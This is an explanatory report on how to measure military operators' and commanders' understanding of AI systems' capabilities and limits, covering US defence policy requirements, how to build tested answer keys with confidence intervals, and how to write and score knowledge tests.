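# Measuring how well operators and commanders understand what an AI system can and cannot do

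## What operators and commanders are expected to understand

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system have beliefs about what it can recognize, when it fails and what it will do if nobody intervenes. Measuring their understanding means comparing those beliefs with how the system behaves in tests. This is particularly important to armed forces because official texts now call on people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations. Many of the methods come from aviation, medicine and driving, where researchers have developed them further. An operator directly uses or supervises an AI system during a task. A commander decides whether, where and within what limits the system is used, often without operating it themselves.

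An April 2024 testing guide from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gives two hypothetical examples of what can go wrong. In one, an operator uses an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a set of categories. The operator thinks the classifier can answer "I don't know", but it always returns its best guess. In the other, a helicopter pilot uses a threat-recognition system without knowing that it fails over forest.

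The operator's seemingly minor mistake, believing that the classifier can decline to label an unfamiliar vehicle, changes the meaning of every label on the screen. Suppose the program has learned a few types of military vehicle, and that of the next 100 vehicles in view, 60 belong to those types and 40 are something else, such as tractors and buses. A classifier that labeled all 60 known vehicles and abstained on nine in ten of the others would label 64 in total, so the operator could be about 94 percent sure that any labeled vehicle was of a known type. The real program labels all 100, so the right figure is 60 percent, and the other 40 labels are all wrong because the correct category isn't on the program's list. An operator who sees only the labels, and never learns what the vehicles were, cannot discover this.

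The pilot's trouble is with silence. Over open ground, a display that shows no threats is decent evidence that there are none. Over forest the same empty display is evidence of almost nothing, and it looks identical. (Real accidents raise the same question, among them the shooting down of allied aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in 2003.)

### Mental models and capability boundaries

Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's internal picture of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do. The classifier's operator has a faulty mental model. The pilot's may be sound in most respects, but the pilot lacks boundary awareness, which is knowledge of where the system's capability boundary lies. The capability boundary separates the conditions in which the system performs well enough for its task from those in which it does not.

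What counts as "well enough" in that definition depends on the gains and losses from using the system. Let *p* be the share of cases the system gets right in a given set of conditions, *b* the gain from acting on a right answer, and *k* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and suppose that ignoring the system gains and loses nothing. Acting on its answers is then better on average than ignoring them when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *k*/(*b* + *k*). If an error loses as much as a success gains, the threshold is 50 percent. If an error loses nineteen times as much, the threshold is 95 percent. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time is therefore inside its boundary when an analyst uses it to decide which photographs to open first, but may be far outside it when a crew uses it to decide what to shoot at. Because a capability boundary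 depends on both the system and its use, anyone who asks whether an operator knows "the limits of the system" has to specify the use.

Knowing a system's average performance doesn't give an operator boundary awareness. For example, a threat recognizer might find 95 percent of threats over open ground and 40 percent over forest. If four fifths of the threats a pilot meets are in the open, it finds 84 percent overall. A pilot who knows only that average has an accurate belief about the system but doesn't know that it misses most threats over forest.

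A system's intended use is the set of tasks, users and conditions for which an organization has tested and approved it. This use should be written down. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It includes the principle that military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. It also requires the regional and functional commanders of US forces to use autonomous weapons in line with their design, testing, certification and operator training.

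Still, a system can be approved for conditions outside its capability boundary. If the paperwork for the helicopter's recognizer reads "all terrain", the intended use includes forest, which the system can't handle, and a pilot who has memorized the paperwork will still misread the display. Enemies can also change the boundary. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as coding errors and human error, so conditions that were safe may become unsafe within hours.

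### How much a person needs to know

A mental model can be crude as long as it lets a person make correct predictions about the things they have to decide. "It works over fields and roads and misses things under trees" is too crude for an engineer, but a pilot who believes it will predict the recognizer's failures correctly. While flying, she doesn't need to understand the layers of a neural network.

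However, a rule of thumb with no reason behind it gives no guidance in conditions that the rule doesn't mention. The pilot can't use it to predict how the recognizer will perform over an orchard, or over vehicles under camouflage netting. If she knows that the recognizer fails because branches block the camera's view, she can guess that netting will cause trouble too. If it fails because the developers trained it on pictures of desert, she should worry more about snow than netting. Some knowledge of mechanism is therefore worth having, but only if it improves the operator's predictions in unfamiliar conditions, which a tester can check. Being able to recite how the network was built doesn't make anyone safer if the operator predicts no better as a result.

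How much a person needs to understand also depends on their job. The pilot has to predict whether the system will pick something up in the next few seconds, and know what she must do herself if it doesn't. Her commander, who chooses the route, has to know how much of it runs over forest and what other lookout the crew will have there. A tester needs to know why recognition fails over trees, since the cause points to other places where it may fail that nobody has checked yet.

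Commanders also have to consider the total number of errors, which individual operators hardly see. Suppose a system wrongly flags one image in a hundred. An operator who reviews 100 images in a shift will see about one error and may well conclude that errors are rare. A commander who approves the system for 5,000 images a day should expect about 50 errors a day, and needs some idea of whether the reviewers can catch them.

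NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, says that the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, and the military's use of such tools came under scrutiny. Whatever part the software played, no accuracy figure for a model would reveal that the data it relies on are out of date, and the person who approves its use is better placed than the operator to ask about this.

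### Trust, situation awareness and AI literacy

Asking people how much they trust a system does not measure how well they understand it. Trust is a willingness to depend on something, and how much people trust a system can depend on a colleague's recommendation or a single bad experience. A pilot who distrusts the threat recognizer everywhere will avoid harm over forest, where it is unreliable, but she will also lose its help over open ground, where it works. Her low trust score on a questionnaire would look like prudence, even though she knows no more about where the recognizer works than a pilot who trusts it completely.

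Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on a system's output, regardless of what one says about the system. They often aim for "calibrated" trust, meaning trust in proportion to the system's reliability. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing systems during development, lists calibrated trust, human-systems integration and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing will be critical, partly to avoid costly rework. Calibrated trust is desirable, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because a person can arrive at the right level of trust by luck or by copying someone who knows.

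Situation awareness is a more closely related concept. Aviation psychologists use the term for a person's grasp of what is happening at the moment, including where the aircraft is, which mode the automation is in and what is likely to happen next. The pilot in the testing guide's example could have full situation awareness, including her height, her heading and the trees below her, without knowing how the trees affect the recognizer. Conversely, a pilot who learned about the forest problem in training could fail to notice at night that the fields have ended. The Department of Defense directive has separate provisions relevant to each kind of knowledge. It requires interfaces that give "transparent feedback on system status", which helps operators know the current state, and training in capabilities and limitations, which helps them understand what a status display leaves out.

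General AI literacy is knowledge of AI as a class of technology. A literate operator knows that many classifiers choose from a fixed list and that some can abstain. He therefore knows to ask whether his own system can abstain, but he needs knowledge of that system to answer. A well-read operator may even be worse off for a while if he assumes that a new system works like the last one. Literacy costs less to teach than knowledge of a particular system, and a single course can serve a whole organization, which probably explains some of its appeal to people who write policy.

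### What the official texts require

Three texts matter most here. Directive 3000.09 binds the US military. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities or autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so a staff officer's planning software can fall outside it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and other governments have since endorsed, is not legally binding but applies to military AI in general. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, is mostly about speeding up the adoption of AI across the military and the intelligence agencies.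 Its section 5(c) orders a training curriculum within 120 days, by early October 2026.

| Provision | People covered | What they should have | What the responsible body must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive, training duty | Operators and commanders | Understanding of the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, enemy action included | Establish training, tactics and doctrine, and review them periodically |
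| Same directive, certification duty | Operators | Training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics, so as to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Certify that operators have had the training |
| Same directive, review before fielding | Operators and commanders | The means to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the system with care | Verify that a demonstration has shown this |
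| Political Declaration | Personnel who use military AI or approve its use | Sufficient understanding of capabilities and limitations | Train them |
| White House memorandum, section 5(c) | "Relevant personnel" across the national security agencies | Ability to employ AI in line with guidance, and literacy on the current AI frontier | Develop and implement a curriculum |

None of these provisions names a test of what people understand, and none sets a passing standard. Some come closer than others.

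On a literal reading, a record of completed training would satisfy the directive's certification duty, even though the duty sounds like an examination. A stricter reader could argue that the training must have worked, because operators must have had training "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Either way, the duty covers only operators. The directive mentions commanders in its sentence about understanding but not in its sentence about certification, although commanders decide whether to send the weapon to a place where it fails.

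Of the directive's requirements, the review before fielding comes closest to requiring results. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that a demonstration has shown that the system, its interface and its training allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also verify that operators and commanders use adequate training to understand what the system can and can't do. The directive doesn't specify what sort of demonstration would count. The review applies to a fairly small group of weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming materiel such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

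The Political Declaration says states should train personnel to "sufficiently understand" a system's capabilities and limitations, so that they can make sound judgments in context about its use and are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output despite evidence against it. This suggests that understanding is sufficient if it leads to good decisions. The word "sufficiently" also implies a threshold, which the Declaration leaves each state to determine.

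The memorandum instead calls for "literacy on the current AI frontier," which is knowledge about the technology in general. A person could have this knowledge without knowing where a particular fielded system stops working. The instruction to train people to use AI systems in accordance with guidance might also cover system-specific knowledge, depending on what the guidance contains.

The same documents require standards for testing machines, but oddly, neither requires any for measuring what users know. Under the directive, an under secretary oversees standards and metrics for testing autonomous weapons, as well as minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for their performance, and maintains a certification process for the workforce that does the testing. Section 5(f) of the memorandum orders standardized methods for testing and evaluating AI, with the same 120-day deadline as the curriculum.

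The directive could have required, in one sentence, that somebody write test questions for each system. There are good reasons not to put the questions in the directive itself. It has to cover drones, ship defenses and guided munitions that choose their own targets, and no single examination or pass mark could suit them all. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose task was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the current version was drafted to adapt to new technologies, and a test written into policy would be the first part to go out of date. Neither is a good reason to omit the requirement, and without it a military service can meet most of the wording by showing that training exists and that people attended it.

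The directive's wording may change soon or may have changed already. The memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. Its instructions for the update concern the chain of command and the pace of AI, and don't mention training. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It also said that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A commander who confuses these categories misunderstands whether the weapon will wait for someone to choose its target. No new version has been reported since, though the department may have issued one, so its training requirements are unknown.

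There is little evidence on how much of this reaches the people who build and field systems, and what there is isn't encouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which rest on a 2021 memo and not on a binding instruction. The office that helps manage education on those tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. The sample is small, and the auditors asked about tenets, not about what any operator knew. But a service that wanted central help designing a test of understanding would find few staff there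 to provide it.

Test designers can choose from four kinds of measurement. Knowledge tests consist of questions about the system that have right or wrong answers, such as whether the classifier can abstain. In prediction tests, people forecast what the system will do in particular cases, or whether it will succeed. Elicitation draws out people's mental models of the system through interviews, diagrams or sorting tasks, and can reveal beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. Observers can also watch people using the system in a simulator or in the field, and infer what they believe about it from when they accept, check or override its output.

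## Building the answer key: establishing what the system can and cannot do

To score how well people understand a system, testers need an answer key, which is a set of measured facts about the system to compare with people's beliefs. Suppose an instructor tells pilots that their threat recognizer misses most vehicles under trees, and a pilot who has flown with it for months answers that it does fairly well there. If nobody has tested the recognizer over forest, the instructor has no grounds for marking her wrong.

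A wrong key can do more harm than a missing one, because the scores it produces look normal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as databases. Some of the tests used a simulated customer-service desk called τ-bench. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. The models were more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and most were also better calibrated, meaning that the success rate they expected was closer to the rate observed. On the faulty tasks, a model that confidently gave a right answer could lose marks for overconfidence. The same could happen to the pilot, and she would lose more marks the more she had learned from flying with the recognizer.

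### From the intended use to a test plan

The first step is to write down the intended use, because it determines which tasks, users and conditions the key has to cover. The description should be specific enough that a tester knows what to put in front of the camera and what counts as a success. "Alerts the crew of a helicopter below 300 meters, by day, to armored vehicles within two kilometers" is specific enough, but "Detects vehicles from the air" is too loose to test.

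Testers then list the conditions that might change performance, such as terrain, light, weather, height and camouflage. Engineers and pilots will think of different ones. The list should use conditions that a pilot can recognize in flight. For example, the recognizer might fail when the contrast between a vehicle and its background drops below some value. An engineer can use that value, but a pilot can't see it, so someone has to translate it into dusk, shade or dust, and then test whether the recognizer does fail in those conditions.

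The next step is to test the system across the listed conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to define the "operational space" and gather evidence on performance across all of it. It also requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data, includes situations unlike those in training, and stays hidden from the developers. If developers could see the test data, they could tune the system to it, and the answer key would then record how well the system handles cases it was tuned for.

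Checking that each test picture is realistic is much easier than checking that the whole set covers everything the system will encounter. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls these two properties soundness and completeness in training data, and warns that gaps can be very hard to find. Test data have the same problem, so an answer key can be accurate about every condition it lists and still omit an important one.

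The answer key also depends on the mix of cases the system encounters. Suppose a recognizer finds 80 percent of vehicles and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of scenes that contain none. About 94 percent of its alerts will be right on a test range where half the scenes contain a vehicle, but only about 25 percent will be right on a route where one scene in 50 does. A key that used the 94 percent figure for both would penalize a pilot who had correctly learned to doubt alerts on the route.

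Somebody also has to set the level of performance that counts as adequate, using the threshold formula given earlier. Testing cannot determine that level, because it depends on the mission. The people responsible for the mission should set it before they see the results, or they will be tempted to put it just below whatever the system achieved.

### How many trials settle a question

Suppose another recognizer, which copes better with trees, finds the vehicle in 24 of 30 forest trials, and the mission requires a success rate above 75 percent. The estimated rate is 80 percent, but 30 trials are too few to justify writing "adequate over forest" into the key, because a system with a true rate of 70 percent could easily get 24 successes by chance.

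A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. One good version for right-or-wrong results is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

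For 24 successes in 30, this gives a range of about 63 to 90 percent. Since 75 percent lies well inside that range, the question "Does it find more than 75 percent of vehicles over forest?" has no settled answer, and a tester who marks it is grading people against a guess.

More trials narrow the interval, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many. If the observed rate stays at 80 percent, 100 trials give an interval of 71 to 87 percent, which still doesn't settle whether the recognizer meets the required level. With 300 trials the interval is 75.1 to 84.1 percent, just enough for the tester to mark "yes". Fewer trials are enough when performance is far from the required level, as some invented results for the same recognizer show.

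| Condition | Vehicles found | 95% interval | Is the rate above 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, day | 285 of 300 | 92–97% | Yes |
| Forest, day | 24 of 30 | 63–90% | Not settled, so leave unmarked |
| Forest, dusk | 12 of 30 | 25–58% | No |
| Snow | No trials | None | Unknown |

Testers can still write questions about the unsettled rows. The 30 daytime forest trials show that the recognizer finds more than half of the vehicles in those conditions, so a tester could ask whether it does and mark "yes" as correct. A tester could also ask whether anyone has established that the recognizer is adequate over forest or snow, and mark "no" as correct. A commander planning a winter operation may need to know that its adequacy over snow has not been established more than they need any percentage.

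The simpler interval in most textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable on small tests. If the recognizer succeeds in all 30 trials, the formula gives a range from 100 percent to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that the recognizer never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows such errors in simulations and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. (The textbook formula rests on the central limit theorem, or CLT.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data. For 30 successes in 30 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 89 to 100 percent. A crew that needs a success rate above 95 percent before it fires would have to see 73 successes in a row for the whole interval to exceed that level.

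These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Thirty passes over the same wood on one afternoon provide much less information about forests than 30 passes over different woods. A key that contains 40 of these intervals probably includes about two that miss the true rate, which is a reason to avoid questions whose answers barely meet the threshold.

### Why an AI boundary is harder to map than a stall speed

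An airplane's stall speed is roughly the lowest speed at which its wings can hold it up. It changes with weight, flap setting and angle of bank in ways that engineers can predict from aerodynamics. In a level turn at a bank angle φ, the stall speed is 1/√cos φ times its wings-level value, which makes it about 41 percent higher at 60 degrees. Test pilots can therefore measure a few points, and engineers can calculate most of the rest.

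Machine learning has no equivalent theory. According to the Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), the performance of physical systems mostly changes smoothly, with well-known exceptions such as the speed of sound, but a small change in a learned model's input can cause a sudden change in its output. The conditions where a model fails may be scattered among those where it works, so a recognizer that succeeds at 200 and 400 meters may fail at 300. The guidebook warns that standard test designs tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are, because they interpolate between tested points. The department's research and engineering office likewise says that comprehensively testing a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope well enough to interpolate and extrapolate.

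Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Four kinds of terrain, three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three heights and five types of vehicle make 720 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 216,000 trials. Simulation helps if someone has checked the simulator against reality. Otherwise, testers have to group conditions and accept that a group's overall result may hide conditions in which the system performs poorly.

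The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and looking for the worst cases with adversarial searches in which each result guides the next test. The two kinds of evidence support different statements. If a search finds ten pictures of tanks in plain view that the recognizer misses, the answer key can include "It sometimes misses a tank in plain view," but not a failure rate calculated from those pictures, because the testers were looking for failures.

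Secrecy makes the search harder, because testers who can't see the training data have to guess where its gaps are. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "black box" components as a challenge because they lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. The operational testing manual tells testers to help write contracts that secure access to training data, trained models and training methods. That may work for a custom-built recognizer, but companies that sell large commercial models have more customers and more to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited and inconsistent transparency about these companies' training data and evaluations.

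### General-purpose language models

A recognizer has one task, but a staff officer can ask a language model to summarize intercepts, draft an order, write code or explain a local custom, and nobody can list every request in advance. The manual on operational testing excludes generative AI until more mature procedures are available.

These models are also uneven in ways that are hard to guess. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and argues that a model can be very good on average yet difficult to use productively if people can't tell which they are in. A model can also do well on one task and badly on a very similar one. *Jackal* (2025) measured how well models turned ordinary requests into database queries. Average accuracy was 89 percent when a request named the database fields literally and 17 percent when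 it expressed the same thing in other words. Those models are now old, but Rabanser and colleagues included models up to mid-2026 and still found that sensitivity to rewording varied substantially from model to model. An answer key that lists "can write database queries" as true is therefore of little use unless it also specifies how the user words the request.

The same request can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on one task. A model that always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while a model with an even chance on every task scores 0. Both are right half the time, but only the first has a boundary between tasks that an operator could learn. For the second, the correct prediction on every task is a 50% chance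 of success, and an answer key based on a single run would give credit for lucky guesses. Consistency was low across all the models tested.

By late 2026 the errors had become subtler. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written after early use of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, says that the model's unevenness is harder to describe because it is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. These are users' impressions, not controlled tests. If they are right, building a key becomes harder, because a tester can check a sum against an answer sheet but needs a qualified judge to decide whether a staff summary answered the question the commander had in mind.

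A practical answer key covers a specific use of the model rather than the model as a whole. Testers can fix the task, the type of document and the range of wordings, then run repeated trials within those limits. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency similarly argues for statistical scores for specific uses instead of blanket approval. Such a key won't cover other uses, but users will try them anyway. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse. The key should therefore list common requests that nobody has tested, so that a test can check whether users know these are untested.

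### What developers' documents supply

Much of the information for the answer key comes from the developer. A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, how the developer evaluated it and how it performed under various conditions. System cards, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with major models, are usually much longer and cover safety tests and safeguards. Instructions for use are closer to a product manual. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems, requires such instructions for high-risk AI. They should state the system's level of accuracy and known circumstances that may affect it.

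These documents are most reliable on design facts, such as whether a classifier can output "I don't know", which sensor it needs and what categories it contains. The developer decided these things, and a tester can confirm them in minutes. The documents may also list known weaknesses, which are good places to begin testing.

Performance figures need more care. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5.2 model accurately modeled 28 of the 34 protein shells it attempted. That is 82 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 66 to 92 percent, and the count doesn't show how hard the 34 shells were to model. Comparisons between models can be even harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared Astra with Fable 5.2 on a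 test of professional work, using different effort settings. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the test's leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Even if OpenAI's figures are all correct, "Astra is better at professional work" would be a poor item for an answer key.

Developers can rarely supply data on how a system performs in the buyer's own conditions, with the buyer's cameras, radio links, maps and tired crews. General benchmarks don't measure this either. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real settings, caused partly by models having trained on the test questions. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday US culture but 12 percent of those about Ethiopian culture. An officer who relied on the score from a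 mostly American benchmark would badly misjudge the model's value on a deployment in East Africa.

### Who should write the key

The developer knows the system best, but it also has the strongest interest in an answer key that makes the system look good. If it writes the training course as well, the test becomes circular. Operators learn the developer's claims, the test marks those claims as correct, and high scores are treated as evidence that operators understand the system. An operator who has noticed that a claim is false scores lower than one who believes it.

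Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing requirements that aren't in statute. If a service skips or shortens its own tests, the system card may be the only evidence available to whoever writes the questions, even if no one chose to rely on it alone.

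Two government efforts could give key writers better independent figures for language models, but neither is likely to show how a particular recognizer performs over a particular kind of forest. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought proposals for software to test any company's model against government-defined benchmarks. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software must also compare human-AI teams with humans alone and AI alone. The program, called Mystic Depot, also seeks benchmarks that have clear scoring criteria and resist gaming, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had announced a platform that will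 grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

The military's operational testers are the natural choice to write the answer key because they examine a system in the conditions its users will face. The National Academies note that developmental testing, by contrast, checks whether a system meets its contract, and a contract may not cover what a pilot needs to know. The Department of Defense manual already calls for operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, so one set of trials could supply both the answer key and some of the users' scores.

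Project teams can also contribute to the answer key, which should include the risks they have identified. In the October 2026 audit of ten Pentagon AI projects, officials on six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, KJZZ reported. But officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, and monitoring is how errors in the key would be found. The office that helps manage education on responsible AI is understaffed and unlikely to fill its vacancies, so the military services will probably have to find their own people to write the keys.

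It makes sense for the developer to supply design facts and suspected weaknesses, independent testers to run the trials, and experienced operators to check the list of conditions. Each item in the key should list its source, the system version, the date and the number of trials. If an item rests only on the developer's word, testers can ask what the developer claims but shouldn't treat the claim as fact. If several experienced pilots give the same answer about the trees and it contradicts the key, testers should repeat the forest trials before marking anyone down.

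## Knowledge tests: writing and scoring questions about a system

An answer key may hold hundreds of facts about a system, but an operator might have only an hour for a test. Testers have to choose the facts that matter most for the decisions the operator or commander has to make.

### Choosing what to ask

A task analysis lists the decisions someone makes in a job and the beliefs behind each decision. The helicopter pilot has to decide whether an empty display means that the ground ahead is clear, and her answer depends on how well she believes the recognizer works over forest, at dusk and in rain. A fact belongs in the test if being wrong about it would lead her to fly into range of a missile without looking, but testers can leave it out if being wrong would not change what she does.

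This rule excludes many of the questions common in training courses, such as how many layers a network has. It also keeps some questions that seem trivial, such as whether a classifier can answer "I don't know".

Testers should check whether people underestimate the system as well as whether they overestimate it. A pilot who wrongly thinks the recognizer is useless over open ground may ignore a correct alert. A test that asks only about limitations would miss her mistake, because she could get full marks by answering "it can't do that" to every question.

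Commanders make different decisions from operators, so they need a different test. A blueprint sets the number of questions on each topic before anyone writes them. Without one, a test tends to fill with the questions that are easiest to write. Here is an invented blueprint for two 40-question tests on the same recognizer.

| Topic | What a false belief could lead to | Pilot's test | Commander's test |
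|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of alerts and of an empty display | The crew takes silence for safety | 12 | 4 |
| Conditions in which the recognizer fails | Aircraft fly where it can't warn them | 10 | 10 |
| What the crew must do when it fails | Nobody is keeping a lookout | 10 | 4 |
| Total errors over many flights | Too few people to check the alerts | 2 | 8 |
| What nobody has tested | A new mission depends on a guess | 4 | 10 |
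| How an enemy can interfere | Crews shoot at decoys | 2 | 4 |

The pilot and the commander should get different questions, even where the numbers match. To test what they understand about the system's failure over forest, testers could show the pilot a wood and an empty display and ask how likely it is that a vehicle is there. They could show the commander three routes and ask which one leaves the crew without a reliable warning for the longest time. A commander who has never used the display shouldn't lose marks for not knowing where the brightness control is.

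### Fact, simulation and explanation

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, describe three types of question that researchers use to measure mental models.

Fact questions check whether someone remembers a piece of information. One for the pilot might be, "Have tests shown that the recognizer finds more than 75 percent of vehicles over forest by day?" The options could be "yes", "no, they showed that it finds fewer", "no, they didn't settle the matter" and "I don't know". The third answer is correct, given the 24 successes in 30 trials from the earlier example.

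In a simulation question, the person works out what the system would do in a situation the tester describes. For example, the tester might ask, "The classifier knows six types of military vehicle. A city bus comes into view. What appears on the screen?" An operator who thinks the classifier can abstain will choose "unknown" or "nothing", but the right answer is one of the six military types. The tester can detect this false belief without mentioning abstention, whereas asking "Can the classifier abstain?" might prompt a suspicious operator to guess correctly.

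Free explanation is the hardest type to mark, and marking it takes time. Testers could ask the pilot: "At dusk you cross from fields into forest, and the display stays empty. What do you conclude from that, and what do you do next?" Under a marking guide, an answer might earn one point for knowing that the recognizer misses many vehicles there, one for concluding that the empty display is weak evidence, and one for naming another way to look out. It might lose a point for declaring the area clear. Free explanation has an advantage over choosing from a list because, as Verheyden and colleagues point out, people can guess a listed answer or recognize one they could not have produced themselves.

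Each question should cover one capability. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of programs that answer questions about pictures, notes that complex tasks draw on many capabilities at once, so even developers may struggle to say which one is lacking. The researchers altered the inputs to impair particular capabilities, then asked users to judge specific aspects of what the program could do. They knew the right answers because they had caused the impairments themselves.

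Ambiguous questions are common, and a draft question can look fine until people answer it. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier et al., 2025) tested trainees in a US Navy robotics program. On one question about AI outputs, the trainees did worse after the course than before it. The most common answer scored as wrong was that the worst problem with black-box AI is that people may trust its decisions without question. The researchers judged that answer plausible and discarded the question.

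### Scoring overestimation and underestimation

The simplest score is the percentage of right answers, but it can't show whether someone expects too much of a system or too little. Suppose a test lists 40 tasks, 20 that a system can do and 20 that it can't, and two operators, Adams and Brooks, answer "it can" or "it can't" to each. Adams answers "it can" for 18 of the tasks the system can do and 12 of the tasks it can't. Brooks answers "it can" for 8 of the tasks it can do and 2 of the tasks it can't. Both get 26 of 40 right, or 65 percent, but Adams would give the system 12 tasks it can't do, while Brooks would not use it for 12 tasks it can do.

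Signal detection theory separates what people know from how they lean when they are unsure. Let *H* be the share of real capabilities to which a person answers "it can", and *F* the share of the other tasks to which the person gives the same answer. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9) = 1.28. Sensitivity, written *d′*, and bias, written *c*, are then

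*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

Someone who can't tell the two kinds of task apart has a *d′* of zero. A negative *c* means the respondent tends to answer "it can", and a positive *c* means they tend to answer "it can't".

| | *H* | *F* | Right answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.90 | 0.60 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Brooks | 0.40 | 0.10 | 65% | 1.03 | +0.77 |

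Adams and Brooks can separate capabilities from limitations equally well, but Adams overestimates the system and Brooks underestimates it, so they need different lessons. A commander might also prefer one bias to the other. If acting on a wrong answer from the system is far worse than ignoring a right one, Brooks is the safer operator, although he will benefit less from it.

Perfect scores need an adjustment because *z*(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of "it can" answers and 1 to the number of questions, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

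Forty questions are also too few to measure either operator's knowledge with much precision. The 95 percent confidence interval for each operator's *d′* runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.0. The intervals for *c* run from about −1.2 to −0.3 for Adams and from 0.3 to 1.2 for Brooks. These don't overlap, so a trainer can be fairly confident that the two operators lean in opposite directions.

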